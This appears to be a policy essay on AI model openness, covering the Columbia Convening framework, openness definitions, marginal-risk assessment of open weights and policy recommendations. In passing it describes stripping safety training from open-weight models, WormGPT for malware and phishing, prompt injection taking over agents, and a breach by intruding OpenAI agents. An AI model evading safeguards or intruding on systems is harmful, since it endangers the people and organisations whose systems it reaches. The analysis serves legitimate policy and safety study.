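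The score depends on which features a reader cares about. Apertus-70B gets about twice as many points as the other model across all six features, but the two tie if a buyer counts only the chat weights and the licence. OpenUK reports that Apertus was among the top four of 123 models in the European Open Source AI Index in July 2026.

The MOF gives the least obvious result, since gpt-oss-120b, one of the best-known open-weight models, doesn't qualify as open at all. OpenAI released the weights under a licence the MOF accepts and published a detailed model card, but the European index lists no data sheet for the model. The reason could be this missing data card, which a few people could write in a week, but without which a model can't reach Class III. The short usage policy might also count against gpt-oss-120b, because White and colleagues exclude projects that add acceptable-use restrictions.

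Apertus-70B can meet the MOF's data requirement more easily. The Swiss team supplies scripts for rebuilding its training data, and when a dataset is too large to distribute, the MOF allows developers to link to the raw datasets and provide the processing code instead. It is still unclear whether every document has a suitable licence.

### What others have built on the framework

The Open Source Initiative was writing a yes-or-no definition of open source AI, but in 2024 it welcomed the paper, which did not offer one. It saw no conflict because the convening's goal "was not to define Open Source AI". The paper also presented the initiative's draft definition as one possible layer on top of the framework.

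Current AI, a non-profit founded at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, used the framework to organise its Open Source AI Gap Map. The map, launched in mid-2026, shows funders and developers which open building blocks exist and which are missing. Current AI said in its announcement that the map's categories come "directly" from the Columbia Convening. Its three layers (model components, product and infrastructure) are the same as the 2024 paper's.

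The first version of the map describes 421 products in detail, including 85 models, 50 datasets and 20 hardware projects. It rates each product separately for openness, capability and adoption, so a model's popularity doesn't raise its openness rating. More than 24,000 other projects have no scores yet. Willison (2026), in *Open Source AI Gap Map*, was more excited by the underlying data than by the map, because Current AI released the data under an MIT licence and anyone can check or reuse it.

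Separate ratings make sense because an open, capable model can still be hard to put into use. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best open model trails the closed leader by only three points on a capability index and costs 60% as much. But in its developer survey, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla attributes to tooling rather than capability. If that is right, opening more parts of the model would do little to close the gap, and the product and infrastructure layers deserve more attention than they get in the definitions.

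### The definition in 2026

Mozilla also examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the "data recipe" required by the OSAID, the Open Source Initiative's definition for AI. The chart's legend misleadingly gives the initiative's ten-point definition for software instead, which has no rule about training data. Because Mozilla looked only at prominent releases, the finding doesn't show that the standard is impossible to meet. Steen-James treats Olmo as Open Source AI, and in the report's introduction Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, praises a Swiss public model whose makers released the weights, data and training code.

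Developers have adopted open-source licensing more readily than openness about data. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* notes that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report have licences the Initiative has approved, but that this does not mean they meet its Open Source AI Definition (OSAID).

OpenUK concludes more bluntly that the OSAID "did not gain support". It counts endorsements from 25 organisations and 170 individuals, few of them developers, and five models that have passed the Open Source Initiative's validation. It prefers approaches that assess each component separately. OpenUK is not neutral, since it partnered with Meta on the launch of Llama 2, whose licence the Initiative rejected. The small number of passing models is also weak evidence of low support, because a demanding standard should exclude most candidates. The shortage of developers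 among the endorsers is stronger evidence, because developers would have to release the data and code.

At the Paris summit in 2025, the Open Weights Alliance proposed an easier standard to meet, an Open Weights Definition that guarantees only the freedoms to use and share. It would give models like gpt-oss-120b an accurate label, though OpenUK reports that some people fear it could undermine the older definition of open source. In 2026, the G7's digital ministers said that the meanings of both "Open Weight" and "Open Source AI" were still disputed.

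The Open Source Initiative has long expected to revise its definition. Joomla Community Magazine reported that the initiative regarded version 1.0 as a "conversation starter" and planned an update by the last quarter of 2026. During 2025 its board was receiving recommendations for a new version, according to All Things Open's *12 Months After OSAID v.1*. On 21 October 2026 the initiative held the first of a series of meetings in Raleigh to examine the definition's effects and how people apply it. The definition's future was still under discussion in the initiative's *Open Source AI Salons*, published on 10 November 2026, and the initiative's website still listed version 1.0.

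## The safety argument, the policy recommendations and the paper's reception

Basdevant and colleagues discuss safety, which the Model Openness Framework leaves out. Their safety argument is the closest their paper comes to taking a side in the dispute over releasing model weights.

### The case for judging systems

The argument starts from the claim that harm depends on how people use a model. Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, imagines two developers who build very different products from the same open model, a scam-call operation and a nurse-advice line. The model usually can't detect which product it is part of. A request for a friendly phone script about a missed payment, for example, looks much the same from a bank as from a fraudster.

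Basdevant and colleagues conclude that models lack the context needed for an accurate safety assessment, especially when the concern is misuse. But developers can put safeguards elsewhere in the system, so judging whether an AI product is safe requires looking at the whole system and the setting in which people use it. In support, the paper quotes a March 2024 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, "AI safety is not a model property". Kapoor is one of the paper's sixteen authors, so the quotation adds little independent support.

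The premises are mostly right, but a footnote in the paper contains an exception for content that poses a risk in itself, such as AI-generated intimate images of people who never consented. It seems worth testing whether a model can produce such images before releasing it, whatever product somebody later builds with it.

Basdevant and colleagues conclude that relying solely on assessments of models would be insufficient, which is hard to dispute. Their argument doesn't show that weights need no assessment of their own, although an enthusiast for open release could easily read it that way.

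### Who controls the system after a download

But whoever downloads the weights also builds the system. The scam-call operator in Krikorian's example writes the surrounding software and has no reason to add a filter. The original developer also can't rely on having trained the model to refuse. Basdevant and colleagues concede in their second appendix that a malicious actor can cheaply undo current safety training once the weights are public, which makes the training "worthless" as a protection against that person. They list the removal of guardrails among their open questions.

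If safety depends mostly on the system, it matters a great deal who runs it. A company that offers its model only through an API can add filters, watch for abuse and close accounts. If it publishes the weights, everyone who downloads the weights makes those decisions instead. The premises therefore favor neither open nor closed release, and someone could use them to argue for keeping powerful weights private.

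Nobel and colleagues add that the developer has no practical way to warn every well-meaning user about a flaw found after release. They say people routinely strip the safeguards from open-weight models to produce extremist propaganda, deepfakes and scams. They also cite WormGPT, a tool built on the open model GPT-J for writing malware and phishing emails.

Basdevant and colleagues mention some partial answers, including release in stages after outside testing. Some projects are exploring ways to patch weights as programmers patch software, though a malicious user can decline the patch. The appendix also includes the view that safety training protects against accidental harm but not intentional harm. Safety training helps the nurse-advice line, but the scammer can remove it, so this view is probably the fairest description of what it can do for open weights.

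### The reply from marginal risk

People who favour open release reply by pointing to marginal risk, since the scammer may already have other tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out six steps for assessing it in their 2024 paper on the societal impact of open models, which Basdevant and colleagues summarise. Suppose a developer wants to release a model that is good at finding flaws in software. An assessor would:

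1. Specify the threat, for instance criminals looking for a way into hospital networks.
2. Estimate the existing risk without open models, since the criminals may already use closed models or ordinary scanning tools.
3. Examine the existing defences, such as the hospitals' monitoring and security updates.
4. Provide evidence or analysis of how much risk the release would add.
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against that added risk.
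6. State the assumptions and uncertainties behind the answer.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues reviewed studies of the risks of open models and found the evidence lacking in many cases. Their criticism was useful, but a lack of evidence doesn't show that the risks are small.

OpenAI attempted something like the fourth step before it released gpt-oss-120b. According to the model card, its staff fine-tuned the model as a malicious user might, and the fine-tuned version stayed below the company's threshold for "High" capability in biology and cybersecurity. Existing open models came close to that version's performance on most of the biological tests. This is better evidence than an argument from general principles, although OpenAI was assessing its own product.

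Comparing each new release with existing open models can miss a large cumulative increase in risk. An assessor who counts last year's open models as existing technology could approve every release because each adds little risk to the one before, without ever considering how much the whole series has added.

Open models have also come closer to closed ones. Nobel and colleagues cite an October 2025 estimate that they lag by about three months on average. Both sides of the safety argument can use this estimate. If criminals can get the same help from a closed model, an open model that arrives three months later adds little risk. But if filters and account bans do stop them, an open model removes that barrier, and the added risk grows as open models improve.

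Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned Congress in 2023 that advanced open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path" because nobody can monitor abuse or revoke access once the weights are public. Krikorian replies that a company can revoke access only for its own customers, and that the people Amodei feared were never customers. The second claim seems doubtful, since criminals can open accounts too, and Krikorian gives no evidence for it. Krikorian argues more convincingly that most of the laboratories that release frontier-class weights, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and Moonshot, are largely beyond Washington's reach, so an American ban would leave many capable models in circulation. This is a good reason to expect less from a ban, but it doesn't establish how much risk the next release adds.

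Under the steps on defences, an assessor would also have to consider that Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model against the July 2026 breach. But this is a single incident, and the account comes from Columbia IGP, which has campaigned for openness. The incident also provides little evidence about the misuse of open weights, because the intruding agents were OpenAI's.

The idea of marginal risk has spread beyond the people who proposed it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, uses the concept of marginality in its paper on AI openness, alongside experimental data on open-weight models.

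### The second convening and "When Openness Fails"

Basdevant and colleagues ended their paper by saying they hoped to add more about safety measures later. Mozilla and Columbia took this up at a second meeting in San Francisco on 19 November 2024, with more than 45 participants. A working group of twelve had spent six weeks preparing a 40-page background document. The proceedings appeared in June 2025. Their named authors include a researcher from Google DeepMind, though nobody from Google had been on the first meeting's list.

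In *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) argue that openness can improve safety because outsiders can inspect a model, build their own protections and bring in views from more cultures. For example, they say developers who can see the probabilities behind a model's answers can calculate accuracy measures that some closed APIs make impossible. They add that developers who control the whole stack can avoid surprises when a supplier updates its model.

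"Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models" makes the system-level claim more cautiously than Narayanan and Kapoor did. It states that safety is "as much - if not more of - a system property than a ...", but that the safety of the base model "remains crucial". It recommends that developers check safety benchmarks when they choose a model. This is a better position than the one in the title of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, because a developer has less to correct with filters if the underlying model already behaves well.

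François and colleagues also acknowledge gaps in the available safety tools. Closed models served through an API mostly come with some safety features, while developers using open models have to assemble their own from tools that often duplicate each other or don't work together. Few safety benchmarks cover images, audio or languages other than English. Defences are weak against prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document or web page take over an AI agent. The proceedings set five priorities: wider public participation, better content filters, shared safety infrastructure, safeguards for agents and broader lists of harms.

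Better tools would help the nurse-advice line much more than they would help against the scam-call operator, who doesn't want to use them. The second convening therefore strengthened the case that responsible developers can use open models safely, but did little to answer the objection about malicious developers.

Paris and Rismani borrow from system safety, an engineering discipline that developed around complex machines such as aircraft. Its engineers hold that safety emerges from the interaction of parts, people and institutions. Paris and Rismani apply the same reasoning to openness, as in their example of the minority-dialect model.

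*When Openness Fails* criticises "most frameworks" for using narrow criteria such as available data and licensing terms, and names the Open Source AI Definition and the work of Liesenfeld and Dingemanse as examples. It cites the Columbia paper, by Basdevant and colleagues, only once, to support the point that AI systems differ from ordinary software in what they are made of. The criticism also applies to much of the Columbia framework, but *When Openness Fails* doesn't make that connection.

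System safety also bears on the original safety argument. Its practitioners look for ways to enforce limits on a system, feedback that reveals problems, and continuous monitoring, because a system that starts out safe can become unsafe. A developer who publishes a model's weights loses most of these safeguards for the copies that other people run. Anyone who takes the system-level view should therefore ask who will provide them after release.

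### The thirteen recommendations

Basdevant and colleagues make no policy recommendations. They report a proposal by three advocacy groups for outside audits before release, but do not endorse it. The first meeting's recommendations are in the *Policy Readout*, where Tiwari makes thirteen. Four aim to enable openness through standard definitions, transparency, competition and access to computing. Five address risk, covering assessments, audits, privacy, liability and international cooperation. The other four are industrial policies and include research funding, education, intellectual property and public engagement.

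On definitions, Tiwari asks governments to support standards written by the openness community. This is slightly at odds with a framework whose authors declined to define openness. The recommendation suited the Open Source Initiative, which was drafting a definition at the time and whose director, Stefano Maffulli, reviewed the document. Following it would also let one side of a policy dispute write the terms that regulators use.

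Tiwari wants governments to widen access to computing through public-private partnerships and supercomputing centres, but warns against strengthening the dominant cloud companies. The warning is sensible because, according to Nobel and colleagues, existing schemes such as cloud credits for researchers are generally selective and reinforce the market power of the same large firms.

The recommendation on risk assessment would legally require certain AI applications to be assessed before widespread deployment. The assessments would cover privacy, security, safety and human rights, and regulators could review them. This nearly writes the system-level argument into law, and it has the same gap. A scammer would not do the assessment that a hospital would do for its chatbot, and a developer who only publishes weights might not count as deploying an application.

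Independent audits could help fill that gap if they covered models before release. Tiwari recommends a standard method for audits and red-teaming, with advice from outside the large technology companies. The method could begin as voluntary guidance within each country and later become binding law across several countries. However, Tiwari refers to "AI systems" and doesn't specify whether an auditor should examine weights before a developer publishes them.

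On liability, Tiwari asks for a legal framework that distinguishes the people who develop AI from those who deploy it, but doesn't say what each should be liable for. This matters because, as Nobel and colleagues explain, a developer who publishes weights "as is" can argue in court that it had no control over what happened next, while one who publishes safety tests and logs gives plaintiffs evidence to use against it. Releasing weights, the least reversible kind of openness, may therefore carry the least legal risk. Nobel and colleagues suggest penalising the reckless release of dangerous components while protecting developers who are transparent, although they warn that broad liability could crush small projects.

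The *Policy Readout* also has a table of benefits and drawbacks for each component. The version below condenses it and adds the most closely related recommendation to each row.

| Component | Benefits | Drawbacks | Nearest recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Reproducible research, cheaper inference | Exposes proprietary technology; misuse of tools | Intellectual property |
| Datasets | Lets people examine bias | Privacy breaches; spread of harmful content | Privacy; intellectual property |
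| Model weights | Adaptation, independent testing | Malicious alteration; exploitation of the model | None that names weights |
| Documentation | Fairer comparisons, warning of misuse | Reveals sensitive information; false trust | Transparency |
| Distribution | Clearer legal terms, staged scrutiny | Legal effects of wide access; strict terms may deter safety research | Intellectual property |
| Guardrails | Public testing of safety methods | Detailed knowledge helps people get round them | Audits and red-teaming |

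None of the thirteen recommendations really uses these distinctions. The one on transparency comes closest, since under it regulators would encourage disclosure of training datasets, algorithms and safety audits, but it omits the table's warning that datasets may contain personal information. The recommendation on computing concerns hardware, which has no row in the table. The recommendations don't mention model weights, the component at the centre of the public dispute.

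The entries on weights and guardrails also omit the main objection to open release, which is that published weights cannot be recalled and anyone who has them can run the model without the safeguard. The risks they do mention include altered weights and people learning to evade a safeguard.

### From the NTIA to the open letter

Four organisations cited the convening to US policymakers before the paper setting out its framework appeared. Basdevant and colleagues note in a footnote that the Center for Democracy and Technology, Hugging Face, Meta and Mozilla all referred to it in their submissions when the NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, asked for comments on open weights in February 2024. All four had people at the meeting, and Mozilla co-hosted it.

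The NTIA's July 2024 report is better evidence of what the agency took from the debate. Nobel and colleagues call it the most thorough policy document on the subject but say it dealt almost entirely with the risks of releasing weights. The convening had hoped to move beyond this narrow focus, although the agency's assignment was specifically about weights. Nobel and colleagues find the same focus on weights in the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, which equates "open source" with "open weight", and in the EU AI Act.

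In their own article, they argue independently for examining AI part by part. They divide it into eight components: computing, data, source code, weights, system prompts, operational controls and records, applications, and human labour. The last has no equivalent in the Columbia framework. They examine how opening each component affects safety, innovation, democratic control and national security.

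One of their examples is a self-driving car that hits a woman in a wheelchair at night. Investigators could check whether the training data included enough people like her in poor light, and use the logs to find out whether the system detected her. The example connects a particular safety question to the component needed to answer it, which the *Policy Readout* does not do. Private access to the logs may also be enough, and this form of openness carries much less risk than publishing them.

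Nobel and colleagues list Solaiman, Seger, White and Paris in their notes on earlier work, but not the Columbia paper. They also thank Seger, who had argued for caution about open release, for comments. People outside the convening reached a similar conclusion, which is good evidence that it is sound, but also a reason to doubt that the Columbia paper was needed to reach it.

On 24 July 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies published a letter called *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. They urged US policymakers to avoid broad restrictions on open models (Miller, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*) and preferred "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" (quoted by Columbia IGP). Chow (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, adds the argument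 that restrictions would drive more users to Chinese systems.

Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, counted 25 signatories on the letter's first day, without OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A week later Krikorian put the number at 35 companies and explained why Mozilla had signed. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* reports that OpenAI signed too, presumably after the first day.

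Columbia IGP and Mozilla both presented the journal version of the framework as a guide to this debate. Its terms can help a lawmaker specify whether a restriction covers weights alone or also training code and datasets, but the framework gives no reason to accept or reject the restriction. Mozilla's decision to sign the letter was a separate political choice, since someone could accept the whole framework and still refuse to sign.

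Even allies had not settled on a vocabulary by then. The letter's title refers to open weights, but AsiaOne's headline, *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026), used the broader term "open-source". Krikorian, writing for Mozilla's side, described the letter as a warning against restricting "open source software".

Most of the visible support for the framework comes from people who helped make it. The Open Source Initiative called the first proceedings "a welcome addition", but its director was a co-author. Current AI built its map of open-source AI on the framework's categories, and Ayah Bdeir, another co-author, now works there. These organisations find the framework useful, which is a point in its favour, but their citations aren't evidence that it changed the mind of anyone who disagreed.

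In 2024, a bipartisan task force in the US House of Representatives described AI openness as a continuum and noted that developers can open some parts of a model and keep others closed. This is very close to the Columbia position. But Solaiman had already described model release as a gradient in 2023, so it is unclear from the wording alone where the task force found the idea.
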